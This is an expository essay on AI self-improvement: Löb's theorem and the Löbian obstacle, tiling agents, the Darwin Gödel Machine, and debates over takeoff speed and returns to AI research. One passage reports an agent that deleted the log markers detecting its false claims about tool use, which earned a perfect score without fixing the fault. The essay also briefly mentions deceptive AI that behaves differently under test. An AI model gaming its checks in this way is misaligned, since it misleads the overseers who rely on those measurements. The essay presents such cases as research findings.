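A mathematician looking at the machine from outside may accept that its axioms contain no contradiction, but the machine itself can't prove this, even with unlimited computing time. The logician Martin Löb made the reason precise in 1955.

Let T be a proof system, such as the standard axioms of set theory. T ⊢ P means that T proves the statement P. Proofs are strings of symbols, so T can also express statements about its own proofs, and □P stands for the statement "T proves P". It would be convenient if T could always prove □P → P, meaning "if T proves P, then P is true". Löb's theorem rules this out:

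If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

T can prove □P → P ("if T proves P, then P is true") only when it can already prove P. When P is a false statement such as 0 = 1, □P → P means that T never proves 0 = 1, and so that T is consistent. If T could prove that, it would also prove 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence L: "If T proves L, then P." Suppose T can prove □P → P. The following argument then works inside T. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, and from these two it proves P. By the supposition, P is then true. So if T proves L, then P. This is L itself, so T has proved L, and P follows.

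### Why an agent cannot approve a successor like itself

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that build other agents. They called an agent "tiling" if it will approve the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Some of the work took place at two MIRI workshops, in November 2012 and April 2013.

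*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a simple agent design to show what goes wrong. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but not fully trusted component suggests other actions and must supply a proof in T that each is at least as good as the default. If a checker finds the proof valid, the agent takes the action. Anyone who believes that everything provable in T is true can see that this agent will never do worse than its default.

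Now suppose the component suggests that the agent rewrite itself as a smarter successor with the same design and the same T. Assume that the successor's default is at least as good as the agent's own. The agent then reasons like this:

1. The successor will depart from its default only if it has a proof in T that the new action is at least as good. The agent can establish this by reading the successor's code.
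2. Let S be the statement that a given action is at least as good as the successor's default. Whenever the successor takes a non-default action, T proves S for that action.
3. To approve the rewrite, the agent needs S to be true, and so far it knows only that S is provable. It therefore needs □S → S.
4. The agent doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it needs □S → S for every action the successor might take.
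5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it already proves S for every one of those actions. That would mean the default is the worst thing the successor could possibly do.

The last condition is absurd for any sensible default, so the argument fails and the agent rejects the rewrite, even if the rewrite is obviously safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. People don't run into it when they judge the agent, because they can believe that T is reliable without proving it in T. The agent accepts nothing without a proof in T, and T cannot prove its own reliability.

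Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle also affects Gödel machines. A Gödel machine can't prove the consistency of a successor that uses the same axioms, and it can't be sure what would happen if it stayed as it is. If its axioms were inconsistent, it could prove anything, and by luck it might "prove" that it should adopt the best possible policy. Since it can't rule this out, it can't prove that a given rewrite is strictly better than staying the same. A change that makes the same computation run faster may be an exception, because the machine could compare the two versions step by step without having to trust either. But a machine limited to such changes would be more like an optimising compiler than a seed AI.

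### Too much trust

A proof system can include the axiom "whatever this system proves is true". By Löb's theorem, such a system proves every statement, including false ones, so an agent that relied on it could justify any rewrite of itself.

Fallenstein and Soares give an example, without formal logic, of the harm that excessive trust can do. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox.

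An agent using ordinary set theory avoids the paradox because it can't prove that its future self is trustworthy, so it presses the button immediately. A good solution to the Löbian obstacle would have to let an agent trust its successors enough to approve safe rewrites, but not so much that it puts off its work forever.

### Weaker successors and other partial solutions

Although T can't prove that its own proofs are reliable, a stronger system can. Consider a sequence of systems that starts with set theory, called T0. T1 is T0 plus the axiom that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 is T1 plus the same axiom about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, because T7 includes the axiom that whatever T6 proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T5. After seven rewrites the agent uses T0 and can't justify another rewrite in this way.

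Designers could start at T1,000,000 instead, which would allow the million rewrites that Yudkowsky and colleagues had imagined in 2010. But each version would accept fewer arguments than the one before it, so the system would lose some reasoning power through a process meant to make it more capable. A parent would also have to reject any successor that reasoned with a formal system as strong as the parent's, even if the successor was better in every other respect.

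Fallenstein found a more promising chain that runs in the other direction. It is an infinite sequence of systems that prove only true things, and each can prove that the next one's proofs are reliable, so an agent can go on rewriting itself indefinitely. This guarantee covers only statements of a certain form, roughly "at every time t, some condition holds", where a computer could check each case. "The AI has not destroyed the world by time t" qualifies if the environment is computable, but "somebody presses the button at some time" does not have the required form.

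Fallenstein and Soares extended this to an agent that maximises a sum of future rewards, as long as later rewards count for less and the agent can compute the relevant quantities. This covers a useful class of goals, but they still considered finding a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

### Vingean reflection

An agent could avoid the Löbian obstacle if it could predict everything its successor would do and check each action separately, but it would then already be as smart as its successor. MIRI's researchers called this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge's point that people can't predict what smarter minds will do.

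An agent can have good reasons to trust a system whose actions it can't predict. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky (2016) notes that Deep Blue's programmers didn't know which moves it would make against Kasparov, but they knew how it searched for moves, which justified their belief that it was trying to win. Vingean reflection is this kind of abstract reasoning about a more intelligent system. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* contrasts a military drone, which engineers could verify to follow certain rules, with an artificial general running a whole war. The general would have far more freedom to invent strategies that nobody had thought to check.

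MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced Fallenstein and Soares's survey of this work. They argued that the standard theory of rational choice leaves this problem out because it assumes an agent can calculate the consequences of everything, including its successor's choices. They reviewed research on agents that use formal proofs because they thought proofs were the best available model of abstract reasoning, though they did not expect real agents to rely on proofs for everything.

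### Whether the obstacle survives without proofs

An obvious objection is that no practical AI works like this. Engineers can't prove that a new phone will work, but they have good reasons to believe it will. A system that only has to be 99.9 percent confident in its successor might not need the statement that Löb's theorem prevents it from proving.

MIRI's researchers replied that an AI would probably want something close to proof before making a change that could ruin everything, just as people use formal methods to verify autopilot software. They also argued that replacing proofs with probabilities had not solved the problems. Paul Christiano and others at MIRI had designed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and Fallenstein showed that an agent based on it could procrastinate forever in almost the same way.

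That showed a problem with only one probabilistic system. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport used this in *Understanding Trust* (2025) to sketch some tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. In the simplest result, an agent chooses in advance how it will respond to every possible observation. If its rewards depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could have chosen the same behaviour without modification.

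This comes close to avoiding the problem instead of solving it. An agent that has already chosen all its future actions has no smarter successor to trust, so the result violates the Vingean principle. Demski and colleagues therefore also considered an agent that makes one choice at a time. They had to assume that this agent's separate choices fit together well, an assumption they called "bold and unjustifiable". They thought tiling theorems were still far from yielding much practical advice.

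The Löbian obstacle limits agents that act only on proofs, but it probably does not limit self-improvement in general. Without a proof, researchers still need some other reason to believe that a successor will keep its predecessor's goals, and they usually propose testing.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The older approach to self-modification was to test changes. Before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber had built learners that changed their own learning rules and periodically undid any change that had not been followed by faster gains in reward. He thought these learners and Eurisko had a similar weakness, since neither method could guarantee that a change was good. Yampolskiy reports that Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson took the opposite view, insisting that self-programming had to proceed by experiment because proofs of correctness were intractable.

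In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that edits its own code, but they tested the changes instead of requiring proof that they would help. They thought that in practice nobody could prove whether most changes to an AI would help. A new testing tool, for example, might help one language model and confuse another.

Their system begins with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and a small amount of ordinary software. The software gives the model one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each round goes like this:

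1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours those with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent looks at logs of its own performance on a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts some of the benchmark's tasks, starting with ten easy checks of whether it can still edit code. If it can, it joins the archive.

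After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20 percent for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to manage long inputs, and a step for reviewing proposed solutions.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. This version gained less, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making improvements than the original. A version that had no archive and always built on the latest agent also did worse, so some agents with mediocre scores must have led to good ones later.

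The loop didn't change the weights of the language model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the self-modifications. The system also couldn't change the benchmarks, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Whether such an agent behaves well or badly depends mostly on the model, so improvements to the surrounding software are weak evidence about whether an AI's goals would survive changes to the model itself. Later systems have loosened some of these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), one called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

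Sakana AI, a company that helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, reported a failure in a separate experiment. Coding agents sometimes claim to have used a tool, such as a program that runs tests, when they haven't. The developers asked the system to reduce these false claims, which they detected using special markers in the agent's logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions, which disabled the detector but didn't fix the fault. The developers discovered this by reading the recorded changes to the agent's code.

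Eurisko's rule H59 had cheated in a similar way more than forty years earlier. Lenat's remedy of preventing the program from modifying part of its own code would work here too, with the same drawback.

Proofs would not have prevented this failure. If the designers of a Gödel machine had used the detector's score as its utility function, the machine could have removed the markers as soon as it had proved that doing so would raise the score. In both cases, the failure occurs because the score does not fully measure what the designers wanted.

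### What tests can show about goals

A test can show that an agent behaves well in the situations testers try. Unlike a proof, it doesn't need a complete theory of the world, and it can reveal mistakes in assumptions that nobody had thought to question. But it is hard to draw conclusions from test results about other situations, or about versions of the agent that don't exist yet.

Even success at the task may be a poor guide to what an agent's descendants will be like. The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this does not always hold. Their system instead judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. If a benchmark can't reliably predict whether an agent's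 descendants will be good at coding, which is easy to measure, it is unlikely to predict whether they will keep a goal that nobody can measure directly.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose that each version of an AI misbehaves in an additional 0.01 percent of situations compared with its parent. Someone who tests parent and child on a thousand situations will almost never notice the difference, but after a thousand rewrites the AI will misbehave in a tenth of all situations. Testers can catch this drift by comparing each version with the original instead of with its parent. But using the same standard for a long time gives a process that keeps whatever scores well many chances to produce a version that meets the standard and still misbehaves. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, likewise warn that a mismatch between the evaluation and the real objective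 can misdirect the whole process.

Rare failures are even harder to rule out. To be 95 percent confident that an AI misbehaves in fewer than one situation in a million, testers would need to try about three million randomly chosen situations without seeing a failure, and repeat this for every version. The calculation also assumes that the AI behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, which would not be true of a deceptive AI.

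For most software, these limits are tolerable because people can correct a failure after it happens. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive keeps earlier agents, so its developers can discard a bad line and return to a good one. Testing can work the same way for a self-improving AI as long as people notice when its goals have changed and can still restore an earlier version. The time they would have to do this depends on how quickly the AI improves.

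## Diminishing returns and gradual takeoff, 2013–2024

How fast an AI improves itself depends on how much research each gain makes possible and how much harder the next gain is to find. In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this mostly by comparing AI with evolution, farming and Engelbart's laboratory. From 2013 people on both sides tried to express the improvement as a rate, and many critics went from arguing that self-improvement was impossible to arguing that it would be slow.

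### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky called the main unknown "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its thinking to get more computers, faster computers or better algorithms, which then let it do more thinking. He described three views of how much additional thinking this reinvestment would produce.

In an "intelligence fizzle", the multiplier k is below 1. Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so an AI that tries to improve itself soon gains almost nothing. Engineers might still build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it would achieve less than he did because the easy discoveries are gone. A million copies of it would achieve only a little more than one. People would remain cheaper than AIs for most skilled work, and chip makers would stop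 building factories because faster chips had little use.

In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy already behaves this way, since people reinvest their discoveries and output grows by a fairly steady percentage. On this view, which Yudkowsky attributed roughly to Hanson, a single AI adds little to the work of more than seven billion people, and growth speeds up as AIs gradually take over more of the economy's cognitive work.

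In the "intelligence explosion" that Yudkowsky defended, k is well above 1 and each round is short. The AI rewrites its software or gets more servers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky illustrated the fizzle with a series. Suppose that w units of work bring a gain of log w, and the AI adds this gain to its next round of work. With natural logarithms and w = 1,000, the first two rounds give

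ln(1,000) = 6.908

ln(1,000 + 6.908) = 6.915

The third round also gives 6.915, because it adds only about 0.000007. Reinvestment has achieved almost nothing.

But this result depends on discarding past gains. Each round starts again from the original 1,000 units and adds only the latest gain. If the AI keeps everything it has gained, it goes from 1,000 to 1,006.9, then 1,013.8, and so on, reaching 2,000 after about 137 rounds and 4,000 after about 250 more. As in Yudkowsky's logarithmic example from 2008, growth is slow but doesn't stop. The units are also a problem, as a reader of MIRI's announcement of the report pointed out. A thousand hours of work is 3.6 million seconds, but the logarithm is 6.9 in hours and 15.1 in seconds.

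### Curves that history could refute

People could find a historical example for each of the three views. In chess, exponentially more computing power brought only steady gains in rating, but better algorithms helped a great deal. Deep Blue was rated around 2,700, and the later Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. The number of scientific papers was doubling about every 27 years, but Yudkowsky doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

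He thought it was a mistake to pick whichever example seemed most like AI. All of these trends were real, so they had to be evidence about different things, such as the returns to faster hardware or to larger groups of researchers, and a good theory would explain all of them.

Yudkowsky gave the example of a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil about Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Kurzweil had a chart on which a $1,000 computer matched one human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion, all at the historical pace. Yudkowsky asked why the pace would stay the same once minds that powerful existed. Kurzweil answered that those minds would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect, because engineers produce the trend by solving harder and harder problems. If the engineers thought faster, he argued, chips should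 improve faster than the trend.

He therefore asked everyone in the debate to do three things:

1. Write the position as curves that relate investment to results, so that anyone can calculate what follows.
2. Say which historical observations would rule out which curves.
3. State any further assumptions, such as how smooth the curves are or how one limits another.

Anyone who believes that research effort brings only logarithmic returns has to explain the history of chips. Intel's research spending grew exponentially, but the power of its chips grew even faster. Yudkowsky argued that any regular curve of diminishing returns steep enough to prevent an intelligence explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers could not have achieved exponential progress. Avoiding this implication would require chips to become much harder to improve just as AIs started doing the research.

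Yudkowsky wanted people to start with a wide range of possible curves for the returns on cognitive investment, discard those inconsistent with history, and see how much the predictions of the remaining curves differ. He did not want them to fit a single best curve, because nobody knows, for instance, exactly how hard it was for evolution to produce human brains.

He admitted that one of his arguments was hard to test in this way. A mind smarter than ours would look for opportunities we don't know about, so someone can always claim that the returns will be higher than any curve suggests. He wrote that an argument nobody can defeat is insensitive to reality, and that his case did not need this one.

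He was also unsure how capable an AI would have to be to start an explosion. His median guess was that it would take much more than an improved optimising compiler, but significantly less than many sped-up copies of von Neumann.

### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom put the same question in a short formula:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into the AI, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to make the AI one unit more intelligent.

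At first, people supply nearly all the effort to improve an AI. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide, describes a later stage, which Bostrom called the crossover, when much of the optimization power comes from the AI itself. After that, each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next one.

Bostrom gave an example in which constant human effort doubles an AI's ability every 18 months, which implies that recalcitrance falls as the AI improves. Thorstad explains that if recalcitrance keeps falling in this way once the AI drives its own development, the AI's ability doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

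A simple equation reproduces these figures. Let the AI's ability I be 1 at the moment when it supplies exactly half the effort. People go on supplying 1 unit of effort and the AI supplies I, so

dI/dt = a(1 + I)/R

Here R is recalcitrance, which starts at 1, and a is 0.0385 per month, the growth rate that doubles ability in 18 months. Bostrom sets R to 1/I in his example. The table compares this assumption with two others.

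| What happens to recalcitrance | Time to double ability | Time to multiply it by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion as ability rises (R = 1/I) | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |
| Stays constant (R = 1) | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
| Rises in proportion to ability (R = I) | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years |

The first doubling takes about a year in each case, but the times for a thousandfold increase differ enormously. Someone who watched an AI pass the crossover might not know for some time which path it was on.

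Bostrom thought recalcitrance was likely to fall, partly because a new human-level AI could take advantage of overhangs, for example by quickly reading everything on the internet. A commenter in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion asked why an AI that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Language models have since done this, reading a large share of the public internet long before they could do research. Another participant replied that an AI might suddenly get much better at using such resources, or might earn or steal new ones. That is possible, but the sudden improvement would then need an explanation other than the overhang.

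The same discussion included a complaint that Bostrom did not estimate where the crossover would be. Any project attracts more effort when people become interested in it. For one project to outgrow the rest of the world, its own effort would have to rival everyone else's, an objection Hanson also made.

### Whether research advances in a straight line

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for neural networks, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017. He argued that a mind is only one part of a system that includes a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture. He wrote that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that a brilliant person who grew up in the jungle would achieve little. He added that the people with the highest IQs do not take over the world. He concluded that improving the "brain" of an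 AI would not help much unless everything around it improved too.

Chollet also thought that civilisation had long been improving itself, but only at a linear rate. Physics arguably made about as much progress from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000. He had already presented a mathematical model of such progress in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), where he argued that science advances linearly even though the number of scientists grows exponentially. In a later interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he agreed that recursive self-improvement was real, but said that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

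Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats random guessing when one averages over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that most of these problems have no pattern at all, unlike those in the real world. He used a rule for predicting coin flips as an example. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of heads of

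(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule estimates the probability of heads at 67 percent. It does well with any biased coin and only slightly worse than a 50–50 guess with a fair one. But it cannot detect strict alternation between heads and tails, which a person would soon notice. In a world with patterns, one learner can therefore be more general than another, although none is best at everything.

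Yudkowsky agreed that a mind needs experience of its environment, but he thought this left open how much it needs. He suggested that an AI might learn to control an octopus's body in three days. He also thought that differences between people were a poor guide to what is possible, since Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, and the limits of the cleverest chimpanzee would not have shown that humans could never reach the Moon.

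These are good replies to the claim that intelligence can't rise far above ours, but they are less convincing about speed. To show that one mind can outdo a crowd, Yudkowsky cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who, led by four strong players, chose their moves together online. But scientists can often divide their work into separate jobs, which chess players can't do. Another reader of MIRI's 2013 announcement gave the example of the physics laboratory CERN, where thousands of people produce results that no small team could.

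Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, progress might speed up only fiftyfold, because the researchers would still have to wait for experiments. He thus accepted part of Chollet's point about bottlenecks, but a fiftyfold speed-up would still fit fifty years of research into one year.

Yudkowsky pointed out that world output has grown exponentially, which refutes Chollet's claim that no complex real-world system can grow by a constant factor in each period. He broadly agreed that science had recently been advancing linearly, and blamed human bureaucracy for this.

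Even if Chollet is right about the history of science, an AI's progress could be different. Suppose each step forward takes twice as many researchers as the one before. Physics can keep its pace only while universities keep hiring more physicists. In AI research, a step forward can increase the research workforce by making AI researchers cheaper or more capable. Progress stays linear if each step exactly doubles the effective workforce, and accelerates if each step more than doubles it. Chollet's history gives an idea of how quickly research gets harder, but not of how much each step in AI would add to the workforce.

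### A slightly worse self-improver

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed with the Institute that AI would eventually transform the world very quickly. In 2018 he argued that the transformation would begin with weaker systems, because before anyone built an AI that was great at improving itself, someone would build one that was mediocre at it but already useful enough to change the economy.

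His argument was partly about incentives. If a company could spend a certain sum on an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone would almost certainly have found it worthwhile to spend half as much on an AI that could radically transform the world without taking it over, since that AI would earn huge profits in the meantime. A powerful system could arrive without warning only if developers overlooked every profitable step toward it.

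Christiano also gave a measurable definition of slow takeoff, quoted by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval starts, since otherwise almost any growing economy would pass the test.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the current doubling time of economic output at about 25 years, or growth of 2.8 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be far faster than any growth in economic history. Bostrom used "slow" only for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, and would have called one lasting a few years moderate.

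Christiano also answered Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build machines, so a modest change to the brain could suddenly make those things possible. AI developers do select for usefulness and will pay for small improvements, so AI's usefulness should rise more smoothly. This weakens the comparison considerably, though developers can select only for abilities they know how to measure.

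Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that an early version of a technology often has almost none of the effect of the final one. He noted that an hour before the Chicago pile became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining, and that a year before Bitcoin, no digital currency had most of its design and handled a tenth as many transactions. He added that a multiplier of 0.999 produces very different behaviour from one of 1.001.

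That gap grows with the number of rounds. After a thousand rounds, one original improvement has led to about 630 improvements in the first case and 1,700 in the second. After ten thousand, the totals are about 1,000 and 22 million. If a round takes a minute, the two cases are very different within a week. If it takes a month, they still differ less than threefold after 83 years. Yudkowsky's reply therefore works for an AI that quickly rewrites its own code, but not for one that improves mainly through long training runs.

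His other reply was that regulation and slow-moving organisations would keep AI from affecting world output much until it was powerful enough to ignore them. He expected output to keep growing by around 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone.

The test could also misclassify a steady process. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes this point by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and the rest. Suppose the AI part starts at 1 percent of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3 percent a year. Total output rises by 12 percent in the first year, 83 percent in the second and 440 percent in the third. The first one-year doubling starts early in the second year, when output is about a quarter higher than four years before. This counts as a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, although the AI part grows at the same rate throughout.

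So far AI has developed more as Christiano expected. Weaker models supported a large industry and helped with research for years before any model could do all of that research. But his main prediction, that world output will double over four years before it first doubles over one, is still untested because neither has happened yet.

### Improvement without a self-improver

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who had helped to make nanotechnology famous, questioned whether recursive improvement needs an AI that improves itself. He observed that AI development consists of many tasks, which developers can automate one at a time. One system might propose network designs, for example, while others write the training code, run the tests and look for faults. A better version of any of these systems helps people to develop the rest. The whole collection then improves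 recursively, even though no system in it rewrites itself or has the goal of becoming more intelligent.

Drexler called the result "comprehensive AI services". Together the services could eventually do anything that a superintelligent agent could, including developing new services. He thought self-modifying agents would become easier to build, but that there would be less reason to build them because the services would already do the same work. If somebody built one anyway, superhuman systems would already exist.

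He objected to the picture of a single agent taking off alone, but he did not claim that progress would be slow. He called the automation of research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. He thought human oversight need not slow the research down, because people could guide and monitor it from outside the main loop.

Separating research from action would remove some of the dangers that worried the Institute. For example, a program that tests network designs has no obvious need to control the world's electricity. But customers may prefer an agent that completes a whole project to a collection of tools, and the leading laboratories have set out to build such agents. Drexler himself warned that the services could make it easier to create a dangerous agent, and said researchers should study how to keep the services from behaving like one.

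AI research in 2026 partly matches Drexler's account, since models improve mainly through the wider work of building their successors. However, one general model often does many of the jobs he gave to separate services, and such models increasingly work as agents.

### Eighteen times the research effort

In 2024, the philosopher David Thorstad made the most detailed case for diminishing returns. He compared research to fishing in a pond. The first fish caught live in shallow water and bite easily, but the later ones are deeper and warier. A better angler catches more, but still catches the easy fish first. In the same way, using AI systems as researchers would not stop good ideas from becoming harder to find.

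He gave several examples. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. For Moore's law, he cited the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up the same pace took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

Thorstad used this finding against Bostrom's 18-month example, which had appealed to Moore's law and assumed that the effort behind it was roughly constant. He was right to criticize that assumption, but this doesn't rule out an explosion. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million, and research effort had to grow only eighteenfold to achieve that. Carl Shulman similarly remarked that Intel did not employ 343 million people.

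If AIs running on those chips did the research, three million times as much hardware would have to supply eighteen times as much useful research to keep the doubling time constant. If it supplied more, each doubling would come sooner than the last. Progress can therefore accelerate even if, as Bloom and colleagues reported, ideas get steadily harder to find.

The trend also depends on how intelligence is measured. If an AI's intelligence is proportional to the number of transistors, the effort per unit of intelligence fell about 165,000-fold over those 43 years, which still fits Bostrom's picture of falling recalcitrance. But if each doubling of transistors adds an equal step of intelligence, the effort per step rose eighteenfold.

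Thorstad preferred something closer to the second measure. He cited a study which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought at most linear performance gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. He thought it implausible that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, although the number of transistors on the best chips had grown by that factor.

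This is a serious problem for anyone who expects more hardware to increase intelligence a thousandfold. It matters less for the amount of research AIs can do, because twice as much computing power can run twice as many copies of the same AI, even if it makes each copy only slightly better. Research output will less than double, since the copies will repeat some of one another's work and compete for the same equipment. But if chips are a fair guide, a small part of that doubling would be enough for an intelligence explosion. Researchers have since tried to estimate the returns for AI software directly.

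Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer with such a calculation. Better hardware requires mines, factories, machinery and electricity, and a delay in any one of them can hold up the rest. Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. But finding a way around a bottleneck takes time, and the economy has had centuries to do it, while an AI that doubles its speed every week would need to do it almost immediately.

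Physical limits are a weaker objection. Yudkowsky compared it to saying that a supernova is harmless because its temperature is finite. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so engineers can't keep shrinking them for much longer, but they can still improve software, build more chips or change the design.

Thorstad also warned against extending a rapid trend for too long. In 1960 a well-known model, fitted to the faster-than-exponential growth of the time, predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and its growth is slowing. He concluded that predictions of sustained explosive growth need very strong evidence, since such growth is rare and usually ends early.

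That is reasonable for the hypothesis Thorstad attacks, in which AIs become thousands of times more intelligent than people, but it is less reassuring about smaller increases. He accepts that diminishing returns may not severely hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge, and an AI might become dangerous within that range.

### Slow growth, smooth growth and time to respond

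Writers on takeoff often conflate three claims: that growth would be slower than exponential, that it would be continuous, and that people would have time to respond. The examples below show that none of these guarantees the others.

| How ability grows | Compared with exponential growth | Continuous? | Time to multiply by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dI/dt = 2·I^0.5, with time in days | Slower | Yes | 31 days |
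| 2 percent a year | The same | Yes | 350 years |
| dI/dt = 0.01·I², with time in years | Faster | Yes | just under 100 years |
| Doubles overnight once every 20 years | The same on average | No | 200 years |

The first path is smooth and slower than exponential, but it would give people only a month. The third goes to infinity, but only after a century. Chollet and Thorstad argued mainly that growth would be slow in the mathematical sense, and Christiano that it would be continuous. Working out how long people would have under either claim also requires an estimate of the tempo, the constant c in the growth equation.

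The total time can also mislead. On the third path, ability takes 90 years to grow tenfold and then less than ten years to grow another hundredfold. People would have plenty of warning if they recognised the early part of the curve, but very little time would remain once the change was obvious.

Even a takeoff lasting several years might not give people enough time to respond. Yudkowsky pointed to the COVID-19 pandemic, when scientists could design a vaccine in about a day but approval and manufacturing took far longer. Christiano thought a slow takeoff would let policy-makers see what was happening and let researchers experiment on increasingly capable systems, but that the world would be changing so quickly that people could still easily fail.

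A gradual takeoff also changes what a safe AI has to do. In the local takeoff that Yudkowsky expected, a safe first AI would have only people to deal with. In a gradual takeoff, many groups have powerful AIs at the same time, and some may be unsafe. A developer that limits its own AI for safety then has to worry about whether it can still compete.

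## Measuring the returns to AI research, 2020–2026

Thorstad's examples show that research gets harder as a field advances. AI research could still speed up if each advance added enough AI researchers to make up for this. In the 2020s economists and AI researchers tried to measure both effects for AI software. Most of them started from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

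dA/dt = c·A^(1−b)·L^a

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning the useful work it does per unit of compute. L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant that scales the rate of progress. The exponent a is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent b measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as A rises.

### The test for acceleration

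If the number of human researchers stays the same, the equation implies that A grows by a smaller percentage each year. The result can change once AI does the research. A laboratory with a stock of compute C then has research labour of C·A, since software that is twice as efficient lets it run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting C·A in place of L, as Ord does, gives

dA/dt = c·C^a·A^(1+a−b)

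This is the toy growth equation with p = 1 + a − b. Growth accelerates when p is above 1, or equivalently when a is larger than b. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = a/b.

The ratio r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If r is 2, doubling the research makes the software four times as efficient, so the laboratory can run four times as many AI researchers and reaches the next doubling of research sooner. If r is 0.5, the laboratory can run only 1.4 times as many, and the next doubling takes longer.

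The table gives one case on each side of the threshold. In both, a is 0.6 and AI has just taken over all the research, which is progressing at a pace that would double efficiency in a year.

| | b = 0.5, so r = 1.2 | b = 0.75, so r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth exponent p | 1.1 | 0.85 |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | 7.2 years | 17.5 years |
| Time to a millionfold gain | 10.8 years | 67 years |
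| Percentage growth rate after a thousandfold gain | 2 times the original | about a third of the original |

If r were exactly 1, these gains would take 10 and 20 years. Efficiency keeps rising even when r is 0.8, and a thousandfold gain in under 18 years would still be a large change.

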